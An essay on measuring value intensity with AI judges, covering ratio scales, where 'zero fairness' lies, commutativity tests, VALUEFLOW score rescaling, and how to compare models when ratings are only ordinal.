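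Researchers who evaluate computer-generated text have also tried magnitude estimation. In *RankME* (2018), Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser had people give numbers to the outputs of several systems side by side, and the ratings were more consistent than those from traditional methods. That is a good reason to show outputs together, but people can agree closely on numbers that don't reflect ratios, and the study didn't test whether a text with twice the score was twice as good.

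### Power laws in AI models

Researchers have begun to use these methods with AI models. In *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up...*, Yang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a magnitude estimation task with images. In each conversation, the model saw a reference image, such as a line or a circle, and chose a number for it. It then saw a second image of the same kind and gave it a number relative to the first. They did this 48 times for each of twelve visual features and fitted a power law to the results for eleven of them.

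| Feature | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Length, area, angle, density of lines | 0.985 to 1.001 |
| Density of dots | 0.941 |
| Lightness, number of spikes on a shape | about 0.88 |
| Position in one of three colour ranges | -0.754 to -0.531 |

For length, area, angle and line density, GPT-5.5's numbers grew almost exactly in proportion to the physical quantity. The model may have just estimated these quantities from the images, which would answer the question correctly without requiring anything like a sensation of strength.

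The colour patches are closer to the problem of value intensity, because a single patch doesn't show what quantity the number should represent. GPT-5.5 seems to have read the greys as standard grey levels from 0 to 255, so it gave lighter patches higher numbers, although the experiment's scale ran the other way. For another colour range, it apparently used the angle of the hue on a colour wheel. In 15 of the 48 trials with that range, it gave the reference a 0, which makes it impossible to calculate a ratio. A model asked how strongly a text expresses fairness might likewise choose a familiar scale and use that scale's zero.

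The power law also doesn't guarantee that ratio judgments multiply. Yang and Chen fitted a line to the logarithms of the ratios:

ln(ratio of the model's numbers) = β + α × ln(ratio of the stimuli)

If β is zero, the ratios for two successive steps multiply to give the ratio for the whole distance. Otherwise, the two steps include β twice while a direct judgment includes it once, so multiplicativity fails whatever the exponent.

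Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured how far apart the internal states of two smaller open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, were for different amounts when the models read sentences containing numbers, durations or distances. Weber's law is the finding that the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli is a fixed proportion of their size. In every layer in the upper half of both models, logarithmic spacing fitted better than equal spacing. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. A model that compared amounts by subtracting positions on such a scale would respond to their ratios, much as the one-operation theory says people do.

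However, the spacing didn't reliably show up in the models' behavior. Llama could tell which of two numerical quantities was larger when they differed by about 20%, which is within the human range, but Mistral showed no such threshold. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, although their internal states had logarithmic spacing for those too. So even if researchers found that a model arranges texts along an internal line of fairness, they would still have to test its judgments.

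Both studies also rely on known amounts. Yang and Chen could compare GPT-5.5's ratios with lengths in pixels, and Cacioli could compare internal distances with the numbers in the sentences. There is no known amount of fairness in a text to compare with a judge's answers. A commutativity test is useful here because it only requires comparing those answers with each other.

### A commutativity test for fairness

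A judge can't adjust the fairness of a text the way a listener can adjust the volume of a tone. A researcher could get around this by using a large pool of answers to one question, such as how to share a bonus. The researcher would first use paired comparisons to rank, say, 200 answers from least to most fair. All of them should support fairness at least a little, since "twice as fair" makes no sense for an answer that opposes it.

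The judge then searches this pool much as a listener presses the plus and minus buttons. It reads a reference answer and an answer from the middle of the pool, and says whether the second is more or less than twice as fair as the first. If it is more, the researcher tries a less fair answer next, and if it is less, a fairer one. Halving the pool each time, the search takes about eight questions. The full test has five searches:

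1. Find x, the answer twice as fair as the reference t.
2. Find the answer three times as fair as x.
3. Find y, the answer three times as fair as t.
4. Find the answer twice as fair as y.
5. Find the answer six times as fair as t.

Commutativity requires the second and fourth searches to end at equally fair answers, and multiplicativity requires the fifth to end there too. Running the searches 100 times from each of three starting points takes 12,000 questions. Each question should again go in a fresh conversation. The searches won't end at the same text every time, so the researcher would compare where they end on average, and could also have the judge compare those answers directly.

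The starting answers must be weak enough to leave room for stronger ones. Ellermeier and Faulhammer had to exclude three of their 13 recruits because their settings repeatedly exceeded the 95-decibel safety limit. A judge of fairness may likewise run out of fairer answers. If both routes end at the fairest answer in the pool, commutativity may appear to hold only because the judge had no fairer answer to choose.

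The answers also shouldn't differ mainly in a visible number. If each answer gave colleagues a different number of days to contest the result, an AI judge could pass both tests by multiplying the days, from 2 to 4 to 12 or from 2 to 6 to 12, without judging how strongly each answer expresses the value.

A more serious problem is that, as with comparisons of gaps, the judge may silently rate every text and do arithmetic on the ratings. If it rates the reference 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, it will look for a 2 and then a 6, and its ratios will be measured from that scale's zero. The researcher could detect this by mentioning different scales in the instructions. A 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to a 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Doubling 2.2 gives 4.4, which converts back to about 5.7 on the first scale, while doubling the original 2 gives only 4. If the judge picks a much fairer answer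 as "twice as fair" when the instructions mention the 1 to 7 scale than when they mention the 0 to 10 scale, its ratios depend on where the scale starts.

The results for sentences suggest people would fail the commutativity test for fairness. An AI judge might do better, but mainly because it is good at keeping numbers consistent. If it failed the test, its statements about "twice" and "three times" would be no better than ratings without an upper limit. If it passed commutativity but not multiplicativity, as listeners do, researchers could still estimate the factor each phrase stands for.

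A judge that passed both tests would need to pass a third. The researcher would ask it to find an answer that exceeds the reference by as much as one sample answer exceeds another, then an answer three times as fair as that one, and then to repeat the two tasks in the opposite order, as in the loudness experiment. If the order changed the final answer, the judge would be treating "three times as fair" and "fairer by this much" as different relations. If it didn't, the judge might only be perceiving differences and calling them ratios.

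## Can one output be "twice as fair" as another?

One output can be "twice as fair" as another only if fairness has a natural zero, as length does. Without one, two researchers could start from the same judgments, put zero in different places, and disagree about whether one output is twice or five times as fair as another.

### Where would zero fairness be?

Take answers A and C to the bonus question, which the judge rated 8 and 4, and assume that the judge's steps are equal. Zero fairness could plausibly mean at least three things:

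- **Silence:** the text has nothing to do with fairness, like a note that only gives the payment date.
- **Balance:** the text supports and opposes fairness about equally. For example, it divides the bonus by hours but lets the manager cut any share without giving a reason.
- **The most unfair text possible:** zero is the bottom of the scale, as it is for temperature in kelvins.

Suppose the judge rates the note 3 and the mixed text 2.4, and keeps 0 for the most unfair text that comes to mind.

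| Zero | Position on the judge's scale | A minus zero | C minus zero | A divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Balance | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Most unfair text the judge thought of | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| A text that is more unfair still | -4 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

The last row is there because a writer can usually make an unfair text worse. Each worse text lowers the zero point and brings the ratio closer to 1.

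Silence seems the best candidate for zero, since a text that expresses no fairness is most like an object with no length. But C is close to that zero, so small errors in the ratings can greatly change the ratio. If the judge rated the note 3.5 instead of 3, A would be nine times as fair as C. Thurstone described the middle of an attitude scale as a neutral zone rather than a point. If neutral texts fill the range from 3 to 3.5, we can say only that A is between five and nine times as fair as C.

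A text that doesn't address a value is also easy to confuse with one that is balanced on it. Thurstone wanted to remove irrelevant statements, such as one saying that prohibition had increased the use of tobacco. But he allowed statements that make two claims as neutral ones if nothing better was available. Kim and colleagues had seven models vote on whether each text in their source data supports a value (+1), opposes it (-1) or is unrelated to it (0), and took the median. Three votes of +1, three of -1 and one of 0 give a median of 0, as do seven votes of 0. When the votes were this divided, Kim and colleagues asked about a broader value instead, and they dropped the text if the result was still unclear.

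### Finding a zero by adding

*The Measurement of Value* mentions an experiment that located the zero of a utility scale, which measures how much someone values things, and showed that the values add up. Additivity can locate a zero because it only holds from the right starting point. Suppose an interval scale puts a book at 3, a lamp at 5, and the two together at 7. If the zero is at z, then:

(7 - z) = (3 - z) + (5 - z)

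This gives z = 1, so the book is worth 2, the lamp 4, and both together 6. The lamp is worth twice as much as the book. This zero is a finding because it would be wrong if other pairs of gifts gave a different z.

The method probably fails for fairness, because a judge is likely to rate two combined texts somewhere between their separate ratings. If A and B, rated 8 and 6, get a 7 together, the formula puts zero at 8 + 6 - 7 = 7. If C and D, rated 4 and 2, get a 3 together, it puts zero at 4 + 2 - 3 = 3.

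Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, give a similar example. It is cruel to make someone run in the heat, and cruel to make them run in the rain, but running in the heat and the rain together might even be pleasant. They conclude that moral adjectives don't have ratio scales, at least not always. The example shows that combining situations won't reveal a zero for cruelty, but this doesn't quite rule out a ratio scale. Temperatures don't add up either, yet physicists found a true zero for temperature by other means.

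### Scores on both sides of zero

The problem is most obvious on a scale that runs from opposition to support. If one text scores +6 for fairness and another scores +3, the ratio is 2. If the second text scores -3 instead, the ratio is -2, and "minus twice as fair" has no clear meaning. Texts at -6 and -3 also have a ratio of 2, but the text at -6 is less fair, so at most it is twice as unfair.

A scale that includes negative numbers can still support some ratios if it has a real zero. A bank account with £600 holds twice as much as one with £300. If a third account is £300 overdrawn, its balance is £900 lower than the first, but we can't say how many times richer the first account holder is. Similarly, if researchers found a true neutral point for fairness, "twice as fair" could make sense among texts that support fairness, and "twice as unfair" among texts that oppose it. Between a supporting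 text and an opposing one, only the difference would be informative.

### What 0 means in VALUEFLOW

VALUEFLOW's scores run from -10 to +10, so readers will naturally take 0 to be neutral. The comparisons behind the scores contain some information about where neutral lies. Judges must choose an unrelated text over an opposing one, so unrelated texts should score between opposing and supporting ones. When both texts are unrelated, the judge must still pick one without a good reason. If it picks each about half the time, the unrelated texts will cluster around one latent score, which would be the natural place for 0.

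However, the rescaling puts 0 at the average latent score of the texts collected for that value. Kim and colleagues tried to include about as many supporting as opposing texts, but equal numbers don't make the average neutral. Suppose a pool has 4,000 supporting texts averaging 1 logit above neutral, 4,000 opposing texts averaging 3 logits below it, and 2,000 unrelated texts at neutral. The pool's average is then 0.8 logits below neutral. If the most extreme text is 5 logits from that average, each logit becomes 2 points, so an unrelated text scores +1.6 and a text scoring 0 mildly opposes the value. A text at +6 seems to express the value twice as strongly as one at +3, but measured from neutral they are at 4.4 and 1.4, a ratio of about 3.1.

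Kim and colleagues also tried two other rescaling methods that put 0 elsewhere, one halfway between the highest and lowest latent scores and the other at the median text. They chose between the methods mainly on how stable the scores were, not on where neutral texts ended up.

In the checks that follow the rescaling, the instructions for both the panel of models and the human reviewers define 0 as neutral. But the models only have to say whether a score is acceptable, and an unrelated text at +1.6 might well pass. If the panel flagged it and the reviewers gave it a 0, its final score would be halfway between, at +0.8. The neutral point can therefore fall at different scores for reviewed and unreviewed texts.

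For most values, 0 is probably not far from neutral, because the ranking-based scores usually had the same sign as the human labels. This is weak evidence about its exact position, because a text that clearly supports a value would still score positive even if the zero were off by a point or two.

For each value, researchers could find the neutral point directly by running a few hundred unrelated texts, such as recipes and bus timetables, through the evaluator. If these texts got similar scores, their average could become the new 0. If recipes scored higher than timetables for benevolence, perhaps because cooking for others seems kind, unrelated texts would not give a single zero either.

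### What people mean by "twice as"

People do say things like "twice as fair", which might suggest that they have a zero in mind. Linguists use phrases of this kind to work out what sort of scale an adjective has. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, use "completely" to test whether the scale has ends:

| Pair of adjectives | Natural | Odd | Ends of the scale |
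|---|---|---|---|
| full, empty | completely full, completely empty | | Both |
| safe, dangerous | completely safe | completely dangerous | One, at no danger |
| tall, short | | completely tall, completely short | Neither |

An end in this sense differs from the zero of a ratio scale. Height has a zero, but "completely short" sounds odd. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz also show that interval and ratio scales can each have two ends, one or none, so the test can't distinguish between them.

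"Completely fair" and "completely unfair" both sound natural, but "completely" sometimes just means "very". Kennedy and McNally note that someone can be totally intrigued by bowling while a friend is even more intrigued. "Completely unfair" seems to work the same way, since we can call D completely unfair and still think of something worse. It is harder to call an answer completely fair and then say that another is fairer. If so, "fair" resembles "safe", and the scale ends where there is no unfairness.

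That end would be a zero for unfairness. Suppose it is at 10 on the judge's scale, and the judge rates A at 8 and C at 4. A is 2 points from that end and C is 6 points from it, so C is three times as unfair as A. But if the same two ratings are measured from 0, at the bottom of the scale, A is twice as fair as C.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz offer another explanation for such phrases. They note that "perfectly ethical" and "slightly unethical" sound natural, while "slightly ethical" and "perfectly unethical" don't. In their view, "perfectly ethical" means ethical in every respect, and "slightly unethical" means unethical in some respect. "Completely fair" might likewise mean fair in how the shares are divided, how work is rewarded and who has a say. If so, calling an output "completely fair" wouldn't place it at a point on a single scale.

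"Twice" tests ratios more directly, but the evidence is messy. Sassoon (2011) notes that "twice as tall" is fine but "twice as short" is odd, although both describe height. In a separate corpus study of "twice", Sassoon found that the data were far from clean once many pairs of opposites were included. Like "short", "cruel" is a negative adjective, but Faroldi and Soria Ruiz found people calling a sticky trap "twice as cruel as a mousetrap". They don't think this proves much, because the speakers may have been exaggerating and there is no standard measure of cruelty.

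Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, takes such phrases more seriously. Volunteering can be "twice as good" as donating but not "1.38 times as good", whereas one person can be 1.38 times as tall as another. Soria-Ruiz therefore proposes that "good", when it describes people or things, has a "round ratio scale", on which ratios hold only approximately. For example, "twice" might cover anything from 1.9 to 2.1.

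The linguist Daniel Lassiter argued in 2017 that "good" has an interval scale and that "ten times more charming" is an exaggerated way of saying "much more charming". One piece of evidence is that "exactly twice as good" sounds wrong. Soria-Ruiz replies that if "twice" only meant "much", we should also be able to say that one bowl of soup is "twice as hot" as another, which sounds odd to many people. But he acknowledges that some speakers accept "twice as hot", for example when a cook sets an oven to 200 degrees instead of 100.

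Soria-Ruiz's own figures from a large collection of American English give Lassiter some support. "A thousand times better" appeared 63 times, compared with 15 for three or four times better. If people were estimating ratios, they would presumably say "three times better" more often than "a thousand times better." "Twice as good" was the most common, with 113 uses, and might be closer to a real estimate.

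Even the round ratio scale wouldn't justify calling one scored text "twice as fair" as another. The different zeros in the first table gave ratios from 1.5 to 5, a much wider range than rounding could explain. Ordinary use shows that people think of fairness as a matter of degree and recognise large differences, but it doesn't show where zero is. The experiments on loudness also suggest that even when people use "twice" consistently, they may not mean a ratio of 2.

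The oven example may also explain why ratios of scores seem natural. The cook has a particular temperature scale in mind, and its zero makes "twice" meaningful. Soria-Ruiz notes that "1.38 times as hot" becomes acceptable if we add "on the Celsius scale". Similarly, "twice as high on a 0 to 10 fairness scale" can correctly describe two scores, as long as the scale is named.

### Ratios of outcomes

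Some measures of fairness do have a true zero because they count things, and they don't require a judge to decide how strongly a text expresses fairness. Suppose an AI system recommends 30% of the women and 60% of the men who apply for a job. The women's selection rate is half the men's, and a rate of zero would mean that the system recommended nobody.

But this is a ratio of outcomes, not of fairness. If another system has a ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it isn't 1.6 times as fair, since equal treatment corresponds to 1, not to the largest possible number. We could also say that the system with a ratio of 0.5 is 2.5 times as far from equality. The answer even depends on which outcome we count:

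| System | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio of selection rates | Women rejected | Men rejected | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 70% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Y | 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 99% | 98% | 1.01 |

The ratio of selection rates shows the same inequality in X and Y, but the ratio of rejection rates shows almost none in Y. Both ratios are correct, and someone still has to decide which one matters for fairness.

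Counts taken from texts have the same limits. An answer that gives people fourteen days to contest a decision allows twice as long as one that gives them seven, but that doesn't make it twice as fair. If a judge finds that 60 of one model's 100 answers support fairness and 30 of another's 100 do, the first model supports fairness twice as often, but it may not support it any more strongly.

### Twice the odds

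The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models also produce numbers with meaningful ratios. If θ is a text's latent score, the ratio of e^θ for two texts doesn't depend on where the zero of θ is. For A and C, the ratio is:

e^θ(A) / e^θ(C) = odds that A beats C

If A's latent score is 0.69 higher than C's, the ratio is 2, and the judge picks A over C twice as often as C over A. A also has twice C's odds against any other text. If C wins 50% of its comparisons with some text (odds of 1 to 1), A wins 67% of its comparisons with that text (2 to 1). If C wins 90% (9 to 1), A wins 95% (18 to 1).

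"Twice" can legitimately describe the odds that a judge picks one output over another as fairer, but those odds don't measure how fair either output is. Two texts that both oppose fairness can have odds of 2 to 1 because the judge finds one a little less unfair. The odds also depend on how consistent the judge is, since a more consistent judge produces larger gaps in logits. If the gap doubles, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1.

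### More fair than kind?

Suppose an answer scores +5 for fairness and +3 for benevolence. Those scores show that it is more fair than kind only if the two values share a scale. Kennedy and McNally contrast "as wide as he is tall", which makes sense because width and height are both lengths, with "as wide as he is punctual", which doesn't. "More fair than kind" sounds better than the punctuality example, perhaps because it can mean that "fair" describes the answer better than "kind" does.

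VALUEFLOW fits and rescales each value separately, so, as Kim and colleagues warn, its scores can't show whether a text expresses one value more strongly than another. Suppose 10 points, the distance from the average to the most extreme text, equals 5 logits for fairness and 10 logits for benevolence. Then a fairness score of +5 is 2.5 logits above average, while a benevolence score of +3 is 3 logits above, so the lower score is further from average. Comparing logits directly doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may be more consistent about one value than the other.

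Kim and colleagues do connect the values in another part of their system, which represents texts from all four theories as points in one space. They link the theories through 274 short descriptions of situations, such as telling a lie to protect someone's feelings. Distances in this space represent similarity of meaning, so they can show that fairness is close to justice, but not whether a text expresses fairness more strongly than kindness.

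Value scores are also used to profile demographic groups. These profiles can show that one group's answers score higher for tradition than another's, because both scores come from the tradition scale. Comparing one group's tradition score with its benevolence score would require a common scale for the two values.

Researchers could try to build a common scale by asking the judge whether text X expresses fairness more strongly than text Y expresses kindness. The answers would have to agree with comparisons within each value. If the judge finds X's fairness stronger than Y's kindness, and Y's kindness stronger than Z's fairness, it must also find X's fairness stronger than Z's. If the judge's answers passed many such tests, expressions of the two values could be ranked in a single order.

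To compare amounts of fairness and kindness, we would also need a common unit and a common zero. We could get the unit by comparing gaps in fairness with gaps in kindness. Silence on both values, as in a bus timetable, might serve as the zero. If both worked, a text 4 units above silence for fairness and 2 units above it for kindness would be more fair than kind, and its fairness would be twice as strong as its kindness.

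A simpler way to link the scales for two values is to compare an answer with other answers to the same question. An answer that is fairer than 90% of them and kinder than 60% is more fair than kind relative to that collection. This method only requires ranking the answers on each value, but adding a thousand very kind answers to the collection would change the result.

Asking the judge which value should take priority when two conflict wouldn't provide a link. A judge may think that a weak expression of kindness matters more than a strong expression of fairness. That choice shows how important the judge thinks each value is, while a value-intensity score is meant to show how strongly the text expresses it.

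## Which comparisons hold if the scores are only ordinal?

Researchers usually compare models by their average scores, but an average depends on the gaps between scores as well as on their order. Suppose a judge rates two outputs from each of two models for fairness:

| Scores | Model X | Mean of X | Model Y | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 8 | 4.5 |
| Squared | 25, 25 | 25 | 1, 64 | 32.5 |

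X has the higher mean on the original scores, and Y has the higher mean on the squares. Both sets of numbers are equally valid on an ordinal scale, so the judgments don't show which model is fairer on average. X is fairer on average only if the gap between 1 and 5 is larger than the gap between 5 and 8, and a ranking of the outputs doesn't show which gap is larger.

### Averages that no relabelling can reverse

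If the scores are only ordinal, we can replace them with any other numbers in the same order. One model has a higher mean than another under every such replacement if and only if it first-order stochastically dominates the other. This means that the share of its outputs at or below each score is never higher than the other model's share, and is lower for at least one score.

Suppose three models each write 1,000 answers, and a judge rates them from 1 to 5:

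| Model | 1 | 2 or less | 3 or less | 4 or less | 5 or less | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 3.10 |
| L | 20% | 45% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 2.65 |
| M | 25% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 2.95 |

K dominates L, because K's share is lower in every column until both reach 100%. K doesn't dominate M, because K has fewer answers rated 1 but M has twice as many rated 5.

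The reason is that a mean equals the lowest label plus the size of each step multiplied by the share of outputs above that step. Let g₁ be the step from 1 to 2, g₂ the step from 2 to 3, and so on. Then:

mean(K) - mean(L) = 0.10g₁ + 0.15g₂ + 0.15g₃ + 0.05g₄

mean(K) - mean(M) = 0.15g₁ + 0.10g₂ - 0.10g₄

All steps are positive, so the first difference is positive. The second difference becomes negative if the step from 4 to 5 is large enough. If the other steps are all 1, M's mean exceeds K's once that step is greater than 2.5. For example, relabelling the top score from 5 to 8 makes the step 4, which gives K a mean of 3.40 and M a mean of 3.55.

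Real data can pass this test. Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition* uses figures on happiness and income in the United States that the economist Richard Easterlin published in 1974. In the richest group, 4% said they were "not very happy" and 41% said "fairly happy" or less. In the poorest group, the figures were 13% and 68%. The richest group therefore has the higher average whatever numbers we give the answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers.

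### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about such reversals for years because governments and researchers routinely average people's ratings of their own happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research. According to their 2018 empirical appendix, these include the effects of marriage, children and disability.

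They set a stricter condition than dominance, because two people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest and nobody in the other group can choose the highest. The happier group's share of top answers must also be at least as large as the other group's share of middle answers. None of their data met this condition. Value ratings have the same weakness. K dominates L on the ratings, but L could still express fairness more strongly on average if its answers were stronger than K's within each rating. This is more likely when the judge gives most texts one of a few numbers.

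Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a normal curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the order of the means only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose one model's latent scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another's have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Replacing each score h with e^(ch), where c is positive, preserves the order of the outputs. If μ is a model's original mean and σ its standard deviation, its new mean is:

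e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the spread affects the new means more. The two means are equal when c = 2 × (1.0 - 0.8) / (1.2² - 1.0²) = 0.91, and above that the second model has the higher mean. Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis of equal spreads in every case they considered.

Critics reply that a possible reversal may still be implausible. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) re-examined American data from 1973 to 2006. As national income per person rose, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. Numbering the answers 1, 2 and 3 gives a slight fall in average happiness. The average rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", but no relabelling made the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang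 did get a significant rise, because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them.

Another reply is that the numbers predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed people in three countries over four decades. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later, and the relation was close to a straight line. This supports equal steps between scores only if the chance of leaving also changes in a straight line with the feeling itself. If the score and the chance of leaving both followed curves as the feeling changed, the curves could cancel out and give the same result. There is no obvious action, like quitting a job, for fairness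 ratings to predict, but researchers could check whether they predict the same judge's paired comparisons.

### How bent is the scale?

*A Happy Probability* (2024), an essay on happiness data, recommends asking how close a scale is to having equal steps rather than whether it is ordinal or not. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, put a number on this:

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest standard deviation the steps could have

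C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. To find realistic values of C, Kaiser and Lepinteur had American and British adults rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average C was 0.17 after adjustments, and 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their height with their actual height, gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range.

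They then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling that kept the scores in order, but only 25% changed sign within the plausible range. Among the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on, almost none that were significant at the 5% level changed sign within that range.

Effect sizes were much less stable. Averaged across nine studies, the effect of unemployment was two to five times that of a one-unit rise in log income, depending on which plausible relabelling was used. So the direction of a difference between two average value scores may be fairly reliable even when its size isn't. In the value-conflict study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, for example, the claim that Conformity shifted more than Benevolence needs stronger support than the claim that one fell and the other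 rose.

The reversal in the American happiness data requires a C of about 0.36, roughly twice the human average. This supports Kaiser and Vendrik's argument, although they note that people seem to depart further from equal steps when a scale has only three answers. AI judges' steps may also be less even than people's, because the judges tend to overuse certain numbers.

### Ratings that run out of room

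Averages can mislead even when the steps are equal. Suppose a judge rounds each output's intensity to the nearest whole number but can't go below 1 or above 5. Model X's outputs have an average intensity of 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while model Y's have an average of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2, and both follow a normal curve. X's average rating is 4.4, but Y's is 4.2, because the judge can't rate Y's strongest outputs above 5 but still gives Y's weak outputs low ratings.

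In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show that treating ordinal ratings as measurements can cause such inversions, as well as false alarms and missed effects. They surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordinal data treated the data this way. They warn that such an analysis offers no sure way to detect the errors.

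Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models instead. These assume that each group's latent scores follow a normal curve, and they estimate the curve's mean and spread and the thresholds between ratings. In one of their examples, a comparison of two films' ratings, the ordered-probit model and the ordinary analysis strongly favoured different films, and the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better.

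Bond and Lang's objection applies here too, because stretching the latent scale can reverse the order of the two means. But a normal curve's median equals its mean, so the model with the higher mean also has the higher median, and it keeps the higher median under any order-preserving change to the scale. It is therefore safer to read the result as a claim about each model's median output than about its average. In the example above, Y's median output has an intensity of 5.0 and X's has 4.4, so their median ratings, 5 and 4, are in the right order although their average ratings aren't.

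### Are averages forbidden?

Stevens also applied the test of admissible transformations to statistics. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he argued that researchers should use only statistics that don't depend on the choice between equally legitimate scales. Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* (2025) describes the doctrine that grew out of this argument. The doctrine reserves t-tests, which compare means, for interval and ratio scales, and prescribes tests such as the Mann-Whitney U, which uses only ranks, for ordinal data.

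The psychologist Frederic Lord mocked Stevens's rule in 1953 with a story about football shirts. A professor sells shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. Under the rule, nobody may average these numbers, because they are only names. A statistician averages the first-year students' numbers anyway and shows that a fair draw would hardly ever produce such a low average.

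Lord's statistician was right about whether the draw was fair, which is a separate question from how good the players were. Similarly, a t-test can show that a judge gives one model higher ratings than chance would explain, but to conclude that the model is fairer on average, a researcher also needs to know what the ratings represent. *Some Issues in the Measurement-Statistics Controversy* (Gaito, 1986) contains a similar distinction, and in it Gaito accuses supporters of the rule of mixing interpretation into statistical analysis. Mayo-Wilson takes an intermediate position, arguing that measurement theory would still matter even if it were irrelevant to statistical inference.

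Larroulet Philippi makes a different argument against the ban. Most researchers are somewhere between knowing that all steps are equal and knowing nothing about them. Suppose four minerals in set A have hardness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 8 on the Mohs scale, and four in set B have 2, 2, 3 and 3. Set A has the higher mean, 3.5 against 2.5, but doesn't dominate, because it contains the softest mineral. B could be harder on average only if the step from 1 to 2 were larger than the five steps from 3 to 8 combined. A researcher who can rule that out can conclude that A is harder on average without knowing that the steps are equal.

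The same reasoning works for value scores. K is ahead of M as long as no step on the judge's scale is more than 2.5 times as large as another. X's lead is much less secure in the first example, where X scored 5 and 5 and Y scored 1 and 8. Four steps separate 1 from 5 and three separate 5 from 8, so Y can tie X if some steps are a third larger than others.

Knowing whether the scale's steps grow or shrink towards the top can also help. *On Measurement Scales* (2022) describes a scale whose steps are known never to grow towards the top. Comparing means then requires only second-order stochastic dominance, which holds if no running total of the differences in cumulative shares is negative. For K and M, the totals are 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, so K has the higher mean on any such scale. But a judge that crowds its ratings near the top probably has larger steps there, and K's lead would then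 be uncertain.

Rizza objects that criticisms like Larroulet Philippi's detach measurement theory from the scientific work that motivated it. The calculations leave that dispute open but show what a researcher has to know about the steps between scores. The researcher needs evidence for this, such as the judge's comparisons of gaps or its win rates between texts with known ratings.

### What to report

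Publishing the cumulative shares lets readers check for dominance themselves. For the three models above, researchers could also report:

| | K and L | K and M |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Chance that a random answer from K scores higher | 49.5% | 43% |
| Chance of a tie | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| Chance that a random answer from K scores lower | 28% | 37.5% |
| Smallest C at which the means tie | No relabelling can do it | 0.23 |

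**Medians** depend only on the order of the scores, but on a short scale they miss many differences between models. All three models have a median of 3, although K clearly does better than L. With an even number of outputs, the usual method averages the two middle scores, which relies on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Reporting both middle scores avoids this.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, use medians because they treat their AI judges' scores as ordinal. They look for models whose answers reflect their provider's interests, such as DeepSeek-R1 on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. For each question, they subtract the median score of the other models from the target's score, and then take the median of these differences. Whether this result is above zero depends almost entirely on the order of the scores. But they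 also test whether the result exceeds the corresponding figure for the other models. Unless that figure is zero, this test compares the sizes of gaps, which an ordinal scale doesn't support. For example, a rise from 1 to 3 is larger than a rise from 4 to 5, but squaring the scores, which keeps them in the same order, makes the rises 8 and 9.

**The probability of outranking** is the chance that a random output from one model scores higher than a random output from another. It uses the whole distribution of scores and stays the same under any relabelling that preserves their order, but it may not give a consistent ranking of more than two models. Suppose one model scores 2, 4 and 9, a second scores 1, 6 and 8, and a third scores 3, 5 and 7. The first outranks the second, the second outranks the third, and the third outranks the first, each in five of nine pairings.

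If the models answered the same prompts, researchers should also report how often one model scores higher than the other on the same prompt. If model A scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1 on five prompts and model B scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, A scores higher on four of the five. But both models have the same set of scores, so a random answer from A is as likely to outrank a random answer from B as the reverse.

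**Ordinal regression**, which includes ordered-probit models, can also account for differences between prompts and judges. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. In AI evaluation, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* combines an ordinal model of GPT-4's ratings with a model of its paired comparisons. About one in ten pairs of AI models switched order compared with a simpler method's ranking. Those reversals reflect corrections for judge biases, such as favouring longer answers, so they don't show how much the ordinal treatment matters. Researchers should let the spread of latent scores differ between AI models and say that any difference in latent means depends on the assumed shape of the latent distribution.

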